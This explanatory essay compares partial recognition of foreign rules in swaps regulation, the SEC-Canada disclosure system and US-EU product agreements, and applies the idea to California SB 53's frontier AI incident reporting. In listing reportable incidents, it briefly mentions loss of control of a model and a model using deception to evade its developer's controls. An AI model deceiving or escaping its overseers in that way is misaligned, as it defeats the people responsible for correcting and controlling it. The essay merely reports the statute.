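# Recognizing part of a foreign regulatory regime: from swaps rules to frontier AI incident reporting

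## What it means to recognize part of a foreign regime

In cross-border regulation, a regulator recognizes another jurisdiction's rules when it accepts compliance with them in place of compliance with its own. Under partial recognition, it does this for only some duties, so a firm might follow the foreign rules on recordkeeping and the domestic rules on everything else. Securities regulators used partial recognition in the 1990s, and US derivatives regulators built an elaborate version after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2025 California included a limited form in its law on the most capable AI models, with a clause that lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that a state agency has approved. The clause does not cover other countries' rules or the developer's duty to publish its safety policies, and it is an open question whether a similar clause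 could cover either.

### One firm, two rulebooks

The problem is easiest to see in swaps. A swap is a contract between two parties to exchange payments whose size depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. A company with a variable-rate loan can use one to pay a fixed rate instead. A swap dealer is a firm that makes a business of taking the other side of such contracts. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US regulator of swaps, counts as a dealer anyone who makes a market in swaps or regularly enters into them with customers for their own account.

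Two of the duties that dealers owe regulators, margin and reporting to a trade repository, come up repeatedly in the history of recognition. Margin is collateral, often cash or Treasury securities, that a party deposits to cover its possible losses. A trade repository (in US law, a swap data repository) is a central database that collects the terms of swaps so that regulators can see who owes what to whom. Neither duty applied generally before 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), the insurer AIG had written about $1.8 trillion of derivatives when it received demands for margin that it could not meet. Bank regulators did not know which institutions were exposed to AIG, or by how much, because firms did not have to report most of these contracts. Congress imposed both duties in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and other large economies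 promised similar reforms.

Schwartz's *The CFTC's Cross-Border Guidance for Swaps and Substituted Compliance Regime* (2013) considers a cross-border swap between the New York head office of an American dealer and the Paris head office of a French one. The CFTC applied its rules to the swap because one party was an American dealer. If the EU applied its own rules because the other party was a French dealer, both sets of rules would govern the swap, and the dealers would have to handle any material differences between them.

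Developers of AI models are in a similar position, since a model released online reaches users in many jurisdictions on the same day. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the state's Senate Bill 53, contains the three duties that matter most.

Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company is a large frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risks are, roughly, risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The developer must also follow its framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

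Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played.

Incident reporting works differently. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds:

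- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

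If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to the appropriate authority, which may be the police. Under the statute, the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, which may be much later than the incident itself. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill instead counts them from the incident.

Frameworks and transparency reports go on a public website, where officials in both Brussels and Sacramento can read them. Incident reports go to a state office, and California exempts them from its public records law. This difference greatly affects recognition.

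### Four responses

A jurisdiction whose duties would otherwise apply to the firm can respond to the overlap in four ways. If it recognizes any of the other jurisdiction's rules, it is the recognizing jurisdiction. The other jurisdiction's rules are the foreign regime, even when they are federal rules and the recognizing jurisdiction is a US state.

A regulator can apply its own rules to a foreign firm and leave the firm to obey both sets. IOSCO (2015), the international organization of securities regulators, calls this national treatment: foreign firms face the same requirements as domestic ones, however good or bad their home rules are. Competitors face equal terms, the domestic regulator keeps direct oversight, and nobody has to study foreign law. A firm can satisfy two rules that differ only in strictness by meeting the stricter one, but it cannot satisfy two that conflict outright. The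 CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020) adds that conflicting and duplicate rules can split markets and raise costs for the businesses that use swaps. There is some evidence of this. A US duty to pass certain swaps through a clearing house took effect for many firms in October 2013, with no recognition of foreign clearing rules in place. Schwartz reported that some non-US firms then began to avoid American dealers and that trading moved to foreign affiliates. Schwartz's source was a press report about some European investment firms, so the scale is unclear.

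At the other extreme, the regulator can assess the foreign regime and, if satisfied, accept all of it. Australia and New Zealand came close to this for securities offerings. From 2008, an issuer in either country could sell in the other with a single disclosure document prepared under its home rules. IOSCO found that by November 2013 issuers had made 1,035 offers from Australia into New Zealand and 80 in the other direction. Australia's regulator surveyed ten participating firms in 2009, and those able to quantify their savings put them at roughly 55% to 95%. The firms are a favorable sample because they had chosen to use the scheme, but savings of that size are hard to dismiss.

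Partial recognition lies between these. IOSCO's definition allows for it, since a regulator may recognize a foreign regime "or parts thereof". The parts are duty categories, groups of requirements that the regulator either recognizes or declines to recognize together, such as recordkeeping or incident reporting. The CFTC, for example, sorted swaps duties into those that apply to the firm and those that apply to each trade. The main argument for working by category is that foreign regimes are uneven. One country may have finished its reporting rules and barely begun its margin rules, and a regulator who could recognize only whole regimes would have to wait for the margin rules or overlook the gap. The drawback, which Schwartz saw, is that firms end up under a mixture of US and foreign rules and cannot know which mixture until the regulator has decided on each category.

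The fourth response is preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. California did this to its cities and counties in SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists preemption of local regulation of frontier models among the changes to the bill. Preemption resolves the overlap more thoroughly than recognition because it leaves no second duty to satisfy. But it works only within one legal order, so Congress can preempt California's rules but not France's. It also takes the decision away from the jurisdiction whose rules are displaced, whereas a regulator that has recognized a foreign rule can usually withdraw that recognition.

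(IOSCO also describes passporting, the EU's method, in which a license from one member state is good in the others. It depends on a common legal framework and on closely matched rules, and so presupposes much of the agreement that recognition has to do without.)

### Substituted and deemed compliance

Substituted compliance is the US financial regulators' term for letting a firm meet a US duty by obeying a comparable foreign rule. Schwartz traced it to a 2007 article by Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, who argued that foreign stock exchanges and brokers should be able to serve American investors based on comparable regulation and supervision in their home countries. The US duty stays in force. A dealer still owes margin under the CFTC's rules, but meets that duty by posting margin under the foreign rules.

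Regulators have not settled how to classify substituted compliance. In 2015 IOSCO mentioned it as a tool of recognition, but in a follow-up report placed it under national treatment, as a way to spare foreign firms duplicate rules. Both classifications make sense, because the regulator has accepted a foreign rule but the firm remains subject to the domestic regime.

Deemed compliance means that a statute treats a firm that meets a specified outside standard as having met the domestic duty. In AGORA's text of SB 53, for example, a developer that includes the required facts in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies issue with a model, counts as having published its transparency report. The incident-reporting section treats approved federal rules the same way. Deemed compliance differs from substituted compliance, in which a regulator compares two sets of rules and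 decides, because the legislature has already fixed the legal effect. The legislature may still let an agency choose which outside standards qualify.

### Limits on firms, and acceptance of tests

Recognition by duty category is different from recognition that covers only certain firms or sectors. Australia's regulator has exempted foreign financial firms from its licensing requirement if they serve only wholesale clients and come from a sufficiently equivalent regime; 638 firms were relying on this exemption when IOSCO wrote. Malaysia has offered temporary licenses on similar terms to foreign professionals who serve institutional and sophisticated investors. Both schemes limit recognition by type of customer, not by type of duty. The CFTC's *Registration With Alternative Compliance for Non-U.S. Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2020) limits it by type of firm. It allows clearing houses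 organized abroad to meet the core US principles through their home rules, but does not cover other firms such as swap dealers.

The two kinds of limit interact, because narrowing the class of firms can reduce the number of rules to compare. The Australian exemption excluded retail customers, so the regulator compared foreign rules on market integrity and systemic risk but not on investor protection.

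Accepting foreign tests can also be confused with recognizing foreign rules. Many trade agreements include "mutual recognition" of product inspections. A laboratory in the exporting country tests a machine against the importing country's standards, and the importing country accepts the certificate. The manufacturer avoids a second test but must still follow the importing country's rules. A chart from Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans's *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (2016), reprinted by the OSCE, distinguishes "enhanced" agreements, which involve equivalence of regulatory requirements, from "traditional" ones, which do not. Only enhanced agreements recognize foreign rules in the sense that matters for a firm subject to two regimes.

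### A firm with five duties

Suppose an AI developer has its head office in one invented country, Arden, and sells its model in another, Belmar. Both countries impose the same five duties, but the details differ. Belmar is deciding which of Arden's rules to recognize. Under partial recognition, it would accept Arden's rules on incident reporting and record-keeping. The table shows whose rules the developer must follow.

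| Duty | No recognition | Partial recognition | Whole recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's |
| Publish a transparency report at each release | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's |
| Send the authority summaries of risks from internal use of models | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's |
| Report incidents to the authority | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's | Arden's |
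| Keep unredacted copies of published documents | Arden's and Belmar's | Arden's | Arden's |

The developer must follow ten rules without recognition, eight under partial recognition and five under whole recognition. Recognition is seldom as complete in practice as in the right-hand column. For example, firms that Australia exempted still had to submit to the jurisdiction of its courts.

The number of categories depends on who draws the lines between them, and where. Summaries of internal risks go confidentially to the authority, as incident reports do, so Belmar's regulator could reasonably treat the two as one category and reduce the eight categories to seven. It could just as reasonably keep the summaries with the framework, which governs the assessments they summarize. California's drafters put the duty to send such summaries in the section on frameworks and the mechanism for receiving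 them in the section on incidents.

Recognition also affects who receives the information. Once Belmar accepts Arden's incident rule, the developer reports to Arden's authority, and Belmar's authority may not learn of an accident involving a model that Belmar's citizens use. It would then be in the same position as bank regulators were with AIG. Belmar could require a copy of each report, or make recognition conditional on an agreement that Arden will pass reports on. Malaysia's scheme for foreign professionals took the second approach, requiring arrangements for regulators to share information promptly.

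Recognition can complicate enforcement even in simple cases. If Arden allows 10 days for an incident report, Belmar allows 15, and Belmar accepts compliance with Arden's rule as a substitute for its own, a developer that reports to Arden on day 12 has broken Arden's rule, and Arden can penalize it. It is less clear whether the developer has also broken Belmar's rule. The report met Belmar's own deadline but went to the wrong authority, and it was late under the rule that Belmar agreed to accept. Whether Belmar can also impose a penalty depends on what its law provides for a firm that chooses the substitute and then fails to meet it, and a recognition clause that doesn't address this invites a dispute.

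Arden's recordkeeping rule, in the last row of the table, covers only documents that the developer publishes under Arden's law. Under partial recognition, the developer also publishes a separate framework for Belmar, so no rule requires it to keep the unredacted original of that framework. In this example, Belmar can recognize recordkeeping and publication only together, because one depends on the other.

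Existing laws contain such dependencies. Under Dodd-Frank, as Schwartz explained, a swap that must go through a clearing house must generally also trade on a regulated platform, so a decision about clearing also affects the trading requirement. In California, a large developer's transparency report must summarize assessments made under the developer's own framework. If a regulator accepted a foreign framework but still required a transparency report under its own rules, that report would summarize assessments carried out to another country's standard.

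## Early cases in securities disclosure and product inspection, 1991–2017

The Arden and Belmar example left unclear what should happen to a firm that chooses the foreign rule and then breaks it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had to answer that question when it began accepting Canadian disclosure documents from Canadian companies raising money in the United States. This arrangement, the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS), took effect on July 1, 1991, and Canadian regulators adopted a largely parallel system for American companies on the same date.

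The SEC worried, among other things, that foreign companies offering their shareholders the right to buy new shares were avoiding US paperwork by excluding American holders, or by giving them cash worth less than the right. Canada was an obvious first partner. More than 240 of the 463 foreign companies that filed regular reports with the SEC were Canadian, according to the SEC's release on the new system (*Federal Register*, 1991). The United Kingdom had the next most, with 49.

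Canadian rules also resembled American ones, partly because Canadian regulators had just moved them closer. *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets* (Greene, Beller and colleagues, 2017) lists several changes that Canada made during the negotiations. In 1989, for example, Ontario began to require "management's discussion and analysis", in which managers explain the company's results. In 1985, the SEC had asked for comment on two approaches: a common prospectus with agreed contents, or countries accepting each other's prospectuses. It mainly chose mutual acceptance, but this required some agreement on contents.

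### Which companies qualified

An issuer (a company that sells securities) generally had to be incorporated in Canada and have reported to a Canadian regulator for at least 36 months. It also had to be a "foreign private issuer", the SEC's term for a foreign company that is not American in substance. A company with mostly American shareholders could lose that status if, for example, most of its assets were also in the United States. The SEC excluded investment companies that had to register under US law, such as mutual funds.

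Other tests depended on the transaction, and the table lists the main ones as they stood in 1991. Public float is the market value of shares held by investors unaffiliated with the company. Reconciliation is an extra statement showing how the accounts would differ under US accounting principles.

| Form | Transaction | Main additional tests | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-7 | Rights offers to existing shareholders | 12 months' listing on a Canadian exchange | No |
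| F-8 and F-80 | Mergers, and takeovers paid for in securities | 12 months' listing; public float of C$75 million; US holdings below 25% (F-8) or 40% (F-80) | No |
| F-9 | Investment-grade debt and preferred stock | Size tests only if the securities were convertible | No |
| F-10 | Most other securities, including ordinary shares | Equity worth C$360 million; public float of C$75 million | Yes |

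The SEC justified the size tests by arguing that many investors follow large companies, so the market price should already reflect public information. It was more lenient about rights offers, takeovers and mergers because American shareholders would otherwise miss out on transactions that affected shares they already owned.

The split between F-8 and F-80 came from the US states, which had their own securities laws. State regulators were willing to recognize Canadian rules only up to a ceiling of 25% American ownership, while the SEC settled on 40%. The SEC therefore created a separate form for deals between the two ceilings, so that states could review those without reviewing every Canadian takeover.

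The SEC relaxed the tests in November 1993. Its *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) requires only 12 months of reporting and a $75 million public float for Form F-10.

### Canadian documents, American liability

A qualifying company took the prospectus it had prepared under Canadian law, added a cover page, warnings to investors and exhibits, and filed the package with the SEC. For a takeover it filed the Canadian bid circular, and for a merger the information circular that shareholders received before voting. Eligible companies could also meet their continuing US duties with their Canadian annual filings, which consisted of an annual information form, audited accounts and management's discussion. Canadian officials reviewed the offering documents. The SEC normally did so only if its staff had reason to suspect a problem, and most registrations took effect on filing.

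The SEC kept the power to suspend a registration, and investors kept their right to sue under US securities law. US antifraud rules applied in full. For most transactions, the company had to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers and promise to help with SEC inquiries. Except in rights offers, its auditor also had to meet US independence rules, at least for the most recent financial year.

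Some commenters feared that a court would find a Canadian prospectus misleading simply because it omitted something that American forms require. The SEC responded by treating the Canadian disclosure requirements as its own, as if it "had set forth each Canadian requirement within the MJDS forms". A company therefore met the US disclosure rules if it complied in good faith with the Canadian rules as Canadian authorities interpreted them, and breaking a Canadian rule also meant breaking an identical American one.

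The Canadian version is a little less definite. Under the British Columbia Securities Commission's *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, an American company that violates a US requirement may, depending on the circumstances, also have violated the equivalent Canadian one. Under either version, Belmar could penalize the developer that reported to Arden on day 12, because Arden's deadline would have become part of Belmar's own law.

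Even under this treatment, an investor could allege fraud on the ground that an omission made the document misleading, so following the Canadian rules might not satisfy US law. The division of labor between regulators was easier because a prospectus, like a frontier AI framework, is public. American investors and courts could read it no matter which regulator had reviewed it.

The SEC's own requirements for MJDS companies grew over time. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in response to accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the SEC required MJDS companies to add American disclosures to their annual reports, including execut
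certifications, assessments of internal financial controls, and information on codes of ethics and auditors' fees. Under the SEC's manual, staff can also review these companies' filings like any others. A recognizing jurisdiction can evidently take back part of what it has conceded without ending the arrangement, which is convenient for the regulator but leaves firms less certain of their savings.

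### Accounting comes later

Greene and colleagues considered reconciliation historically the greatest burden on companies using the system. The SEC had planned to drop it for filings made on or after July 1, 1993. On June 28 of that year, it extended the requirement indefinitely, according to the British Columbia Securities Commission's *Amendments to National Policy Statement No. 47* (1993).

In a rule dated December 21, 2007, published as *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), the SEC stopped requiring foreign private issuers that used International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) to reconcile their accounts to U.S. GAAP. The rule took effect on March 4, 2008, and covered financial years ending after November 15, 2007. It applied only to IFRS as issued by the London-based International Accounting Standards Board. Companies using national variants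 or other accounting principles still had to reconcile (Mondaq, 2008).

Canadian companies gained little from this at first because most used Canadian accounting principles. Canada then moved its public companies to IFRS for financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2011, or a year later for some businesses with regulated prices. This change ended reconciliation under the MJDS.

The SEC therefore recognized Canadian issuers' accounting almost two decades after the other categories, and for a different reason. It accepted an international standard, which Canada then adopted, but never accepted Canadian accounting principles for ordinary share offerings. When a regulator distrusts a particular foreign rule, a shared standard may be more promising than years of additional experience with that rule.

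Removing this duty also changed who could use the rest of the system. Forms F-9 and F-10 now required the same disclosures, so the SEC abolished F-9 at the end of 2012. Some subsidiaries that had sold investment-grade debt on F-9 could not move to F-10 because they lacked the required public float or a guarantee from their parent company.

### One partner, or six

The SEC intended to extend the MJDS to other countries, but it still covers only Canada, as Goodmans' *SEC Requests Comment on Foreign Private Issuer Definition* notes. In 1998 the SEC proposed a rewrite of its offering rules that would probably have eliminated the system. Canadian regulators, Canadian companies and some American lawyers objected, and the SEC largely withdrew the proposal. Greene and colleagues call the MJDS an outlier in SEC policy, which has since favored a single set of disclosure standards for all foreign companies.

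The system was still operating in 2025, when the SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* asked whether to narrow the class of foreign companies that receive special treatment. SEC staff had found that most companies filing the standard foreign annual report, which MJDS companies do not use, had shares that traded almost exclusively in the United States. Some came from countries that relied mainly on American rules to regulate them. Recognition makes little sense in such cases because there is hardly any foreign supervision to recognize.

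The SEC listed mutual recognition among its possible responses, but by mid-2026 it had not proposed a new definition, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Foreign Private Issuers Have You Assessed Your Status Under U.S. Securities Law*. The SEC had proposed easing reporting for American companies, but Torys' *SEC delivers on promise of reforms* (2026) described any comparable changes for MJDS companies as still to be determined.

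A much narrower form of recognition has spread faster. In 1991 the SEC exempted directors and officers of Canadian foreign private issuers from reporting their own dealings in their companies' shares. Torys' *SEC grants exemptive relief from Section 16 reporting to Canadian issuers* (2026) explains that in December 2025 Congress ended that exemption for directors and officers of foreign companies, effective March 18, 2026. On March 5 the SEC restored much of it by order. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) list the qualifying jurisdictions as Canada, Chile, the European Economic Area, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

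A director or officer can use the exemption only if they report under the foreign rule. Six jurisdictions have qualified for recognition of this single duty, while only one has qualified for the much broader MJDS in 35 years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because insider reports are short and standardized, but it suggests that a regulator can approve more foreign regimes when it has less to compare.

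### Six product annexes, 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) took the idea of separate categories further by giving each product sector its own annex. There were six:

- telecommunications equipment;
- electromagnetic compatibility, meaning limits on radio interference;
- electrical safety;
- recreational craft;
- good manufacturing practice for medicines;
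- medical devices.

The parties mostly accepted foreign tests rather than foreign rules. Recognition still had to offer assurance equivalent to that of each side's own procedures, according to the preamble reproduced in *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

The agreement entered into force in December 1998, and the telecommunications and electromagnetic annexes came into use about two years later. The US Trade Representative's index, *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement*, dates the announcement of their start to January 17, 2001. The telecommunications annex covered telephone equipment, radio transmitters and information technology. The electromagnetic annex covered radios and video recorders entering the United States and most electrical and electronic goods going to the EU. International Information Programs, a US government information service, put annual trade in all the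 sectors the agreement covered at over $60 billion.

The annex on recreational craft also came into use. The annexes on electrical safety and medical devices did not become fully operational, and the original annex on medicines stalled. A parallel *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway has annexes only for telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft.

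The failures had much to do with the agencies in charge. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires many electrical products used in workplaces to be approved by a laboratory that it has recognized itself, and it would not let European governments choose those laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a harder decision under the medicines annex, because it had to vouch for a foreign government's inspectors rather than only accept a laboratory's measurements. It had three years to decide whether the inspectorate of each EU member state was equivalent to its own, and the period ended in 2001 without a general finding of equivalence.

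Each annex could operate without the others, so these failures did not delay trade in radios. A single decision on all six sectors would probably have had to wait for the FDA.

### Medicine factories, 2017

A second attempt at recognizing medicines inspections became possible after Congress passed the FDA Safety and Innovation Act in 2012. The act let the FDA rely on foreign inspectors capable of conducting inspections that met US requirements. That capability was easier to establish than the equivalence of two whole systems. The United States and the EU rewrote the medicines annex in 2017, and the new version began operating on November 1 of that year.

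Under the new annex, the FDA can rely on an Italian inspection of a factory in Italy, and EU authorities can rely on an FDA inspection of one in New Jersey. Each side may still send its own inspectors. The annex covers the manufacturing of most human medicines, including many biological ones, and of their active ingredients. It excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary vaccines. It initially left out human vaccines and medicines made from plasma, deferring a decision on whether to include them.

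The FDA and the EU recognize each other's factory inspections but not each other's drug approvals. Each decides for itself whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, so a company whose factory has passed inspection in Europe still needs American approval for the drug. Approval depends partly on inspection, since a regulator wants to know that the factory can make the product reliably. But both regulators can use the same inspection report in their separate approval decisions, so they could recognize inspections without also recognizing approvals.

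The FDA also divided the task by country. It began with eight inspectorates (Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom) and approved the last of the then 28 member states in July 2019. The EU lifted its requirement that importers retest each batch of medicine from the United States only after the FDA had approved all 28, so American exporters had to wait for the slowest assessment. In May 2023 the two sides extended the annex to veterinary medicines.

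Regulators need to read inspection reports to rely on them, but the reports often contain trade secrets. In August 2017, before the annex began operating, the FDA and its EU counterparts therefore signed a confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to share unredacted reports. The MJDS had needed no such commitment because prospectuses were public.

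## Categories redrawn and tied together, 2020–2026

In 2013 the CFTC divided swaps duties into entity-level (firm-wide) and transaction-level (trade-by-trade) requirements, but only in guidance. In July 2020 it replaced much of that guidance with a binding rule that re-sorted the duties into Groups A, B and C. The SEC, which regulates a smaller class of swaps, began recognizing foreign swaps rules a few months later and divided the duties differently.

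### Groups A, B and C

Group A contains duties that a firm performs once for its whole business. A dealer must appoint a chief compliance officer, run an internal risk management program, keep full records of its swaps business and adopt policies against restraining trade. The CFTC considered it impractical to apply such duties to only some trades.

Group B contains duties that a dealer can perform differently for different trading partners. These include written trading agreements, prompt confirmation of trades and daily trading records. Group B also covers reconciliation, in which two parties check that their records of outstanding swaps agree, and compression, in which they cancel swaps that offset each other.

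Group C consists of customer protections. A dealer must check that a customer is legally eligible to trade swaps, disclose material information to the customer, and recommend only suitable swaps. It must also offer to keep the customer's initial margin (collateral against future price changes) separate, unless other rules already require this.

The table compares the old and new classifications. An uncleared swap is one that does not pass through a clearing house.

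| Duty | Level in 2013 | Place in the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer, risk management, most swap records | Entity | Group A |
| Records of complaints and marketing | Entity (separate subcategory) | Group A |
| Antitrust policies | Not covered | Group A |
| Trading agreements, confirmation, reconciliation, compression, daily trading records | Transaction | Group B |
| Conduct toward customers | Transaction (separate subcategory) | Group C |
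| Optional separation of initial margin | Transaction | Group C |
| Capital | Entity | Outside; separate 2020 capital rule |
| Other margin duties for uncleared swaps | Transaction | Outside; 2016 margin rule |
| Reporting to trade repositories, reporting by large traders | Entity | Outside; left for later |
| Clearing, trading on regulated platforms, real-time public reporting | Transaction | Outside; left for later |

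The CFTC promised separate rules for the duties in the last two rows and left its 2013 guidance in place in the meantime. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules* describes the rule as covering most, but not all, of a dealer's duties. The omissions are large, since they include margin and reporting to repositories, the two reforms that followed AIG's collapse.

The CFTC changed the labels because the new rule covered a different set of duties and the old names might have confused people. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy group, objected that "entity-level" and "transaction-level" were easy to understand and that the CFTC had given no clear reason to abandon them. The old names were more informative than letters, but the new groups are tidier in at least one respect, because the 2013 guidance had split a single recordkeeping rule between two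 subcategories.

Two financial trade associations asked the CFTC to move two duties into Group C, where trades between foreign parties enjoy broader exceptions. The CFTC moved the duty to separate initial margin, agreeing that it was mainly a customer protection because customers decide whether to ask for separation. It refused to move the duty to record what a dealer and customer say before a trade. The associations regarded these as records of sales practices, but the CFTC also used them to detect market abuse and left the duty in Group B. A duty that serves two purposes could reasonably go in either group, and the choice determines whether a foreign rule can replace it.

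### Where a foreign rule is enough

A non-US dealer can meet its Group A duties by following comparable home rules for its entire business, including its trades with Americans. For Group B duties, non-US dealers and the foreign branches of US dealers can follow comparable foreign rules for swaps made abroad with foreign counterparties, a term that includes the foreign branches of American banks. Non-US dealers can also do so for some swaps they book in their US branches. Otherwise, US dealers must follow US rules, because the CFTC believes Congress intended Dodd-Frank to apply to them in full.

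Suppose the CFTC has found the relevant Japanese rules comparable to its own, and a Japanese dealer trades with three parties. One is a manufacturer in Osaka with no American parent or guarantor.

| Duties | Manufacturer in Osaka | Tokyo branch of an American bank | Company in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Japanese rules | Japanese rules | Japanese rules |
| Group B | No US duty | Japanese rules | US rules |
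| Group C | No US duty | No US duty | US rules |

The CFTC does not recognize foreign rules as a substitute for its own in Group C. It exempts most swaps between foreign parties from these duties, on the ground that foreign governments have the greater interest in protecting customers in their own markets, but it applies its own rules when the customer is American. This is a policy choice that the nature of the duties doesn't require. The trade associations pointed out that the SEC allows foreign dealers to follow home rules on customer conduct even when the customer is American. The CFTC answered only that it had a strong supervisory interest in applying its own rules.

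The rule also contains exceptions, which remove a US duty whether or not a comparable foreign one exists. For example, foreign branches of a US dealer may skip Group B duties in markets where no substituted compliance is available, up to 5% of the dealer's swaps by face value in any quarter. The trade associations wanted a separate 5% allowance for each Group B duty, which would have given firms more flexibility. The CFTC refused, partly because so many allowances would have been hard for dealers to track and for regulators to check. A swap therefore counts in full toward the limit even if the branch skips only one duty.

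The groups also affect how the CFTC compares regimes. It does not have to find a foreign counterpart for every Group A or Group B duty if the foreign regime, taken as a whole, serves the same purpose as the group. It may also consider supervisory guidelines that are not formal requirements. Four commenters, including the trading firm Citadel and the advocacy group Better Markets, objected that this approach gave the CFTC too much discretion. Their objection is stronger for wider categories, because a favorable overall judgment of a group can hide a serious gap in one of its duties.

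Two CFTC commissioners, Dan Berkovitz and Rostin Behnam, dissented. According to Skadden's *CFTC Finalizes Cross-Border Swaps Rule* (2020), Berkovitz thought the rule weakened the standards for substituted compliance, and Behnam thought its deference "opens a gaping hole in the federal regulatory structure". But the CFTC kept its power to examine every registered dealer. If a dealer breaks a foreign rule it relies on, the CFTC can treat this as a violation of the corresponding US rule, much as the SEC does with Canadian prospectuses.

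### Choosing from the SEC's list

The SEC regulates security-based swaps, whose payments depend on a single security or loan, or on a narrow group of securities. It issued its first substituted compliance order for dealers in these swaps in December 2020, in response to an application from BaFin, the German financial regulator. Orders for France, the United Kingdom, Spain and Switzerland followed.

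In its UK order of 2021, the SEC grouped the eligible duties into five sets:

- risk control;
- capital and margin;
- internal supervision and compliance;
- counterparty protection;
- recordkeeping, reporting, notification and securities counts.

A securities count is a periodic check that the securities a firm holds match its books. Risk control includes trade confirmation, reconciliation, compression and trading agreements. The CFTC had put all of these in Group B and risk management in Group A, so two US regulators applying similar provisions of the same statute grouped the duties differently.

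The SEC's 2020 order on Germany lets a firm choose substituted compliance for some duties and not others. For example, a dealer in Frankfurt could follow German rules on risk control and SEC rules on counterparty protection. This might suit a firm that already had systems for dealing with American customers. The firm must notify the SEC in writing that it intends to use the order, and it must meet the conditions attached to each part it uses.

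A firm must also be legally subject to the German rule and comply with it; voluntary compliance is not enough. For example, the SEC said that a German dealer's branch in a third country could not use the order if the relevant German or EU rules did not apply to its swaps business there. This requirement prevents a firm from substituting a rule that no foreign regulator would enforce against it.

A firm that breaks the German rule also violates the corresponding US rule, though the breach does not automatically end recognition. The SEC can then decide whether to take enforcement action.

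### Linked duties

Letting firms choose which duties to meet under foreign rules creates a problem for recordkeeping. Suppose the Frankfurt dealer followed the SEC's capital rule but kept its capital records under German law. An SEC examiner would have to check an American calculation using records designed for a German one, which might lack some of the necessary figures. The SEC therefore links certain recordkeeping duties to the rules that the records document. The dealer can keep its capital records under German rules only if it also follows German rules for capital.

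In 2020, BaFin sought recognition for recordkeeping but not for capital and margin rules for nonbank firms. When it later asked the SEC to add capital and margin, it also asked for the "related" duties of recordkeeping, reporting, notification and securities counts, as the SEC noted in its amended order of October 2021. The first order had recognized German recordkeeping but left open the treatment of records that depended on a capital rule the SEC had yet to assess. The SEC agreed to add capital and margin and, according to Patel's *SEC Acts on Substituted Compliance for German, French, UK, and Spanish SBSDs*, revised the recordkeeping and notification provisions at the same time.

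The CFTC had encountered related problems in its 2020 rule, when it had to account for other regulations tied to the ones it meant to let foreign rules replace. Two of its regulations required dealers, in almost identical words, to keep full records of their swaps business. Dealers would have gained nothing if foreign rules could replace only one of them, so the CFTC added the duplicate to Group A. Another regulation sets general standards for how long firms must keep records and how accessible those records must be. The CFTC decided that these standards would no longer apply to a dealer whose home rules replaced a recordkeeping duty that incorporated them.

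Access to information can also limit which duties a regulator recognizes. BaFin shares the supervision of some German firms with the European Central Bank (ECB), which may hold records that BaFin cannot pass on without the ECB's consent. In its cooperation agreement with the SEC, BaFin promised to use its best efforts to help obtain them. The SEC accepted that arrangement for an application that did not include capital and margin. A regulator might reasonably want firmer assurances before relying on foreign supervision of a firm's finances.

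### What stayed under US rules

The SEC never offered recognition in these orders for the following:

- prohibitions on fraud;
- duties in trades with customers who do not meet the legal test for sophisticated parties;
- the segregation of customer assets;
- clearing when a counterparty chooses it;
- reporting trades to regulators and publishing trade data;
- the registration of securities offerings.

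The recognition that the SEC gave Canadian issuers in 1991 also excluded fraud. The exclusion of trade reporting is more relevant to incident reporting, because both kinds of report are of little use to a regulator that never receives them. But a firm's internal risk controls can work equally well under either country's rules without US regulators receiving any documents.

The SEC still required financial reports from foreign dealers when it accepted foreign capital rules. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Specifies Financial Reporting Conditions for Non-U.S. SBSDs*, nonbank dealers using substituted compliance must file a version of the FOCUS report, the SEC's standard financial form, within 35 days of the end of each month. Dealers supervised by bank regulators file a shorter version each quarter.

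### Foreign capital rules and American notices

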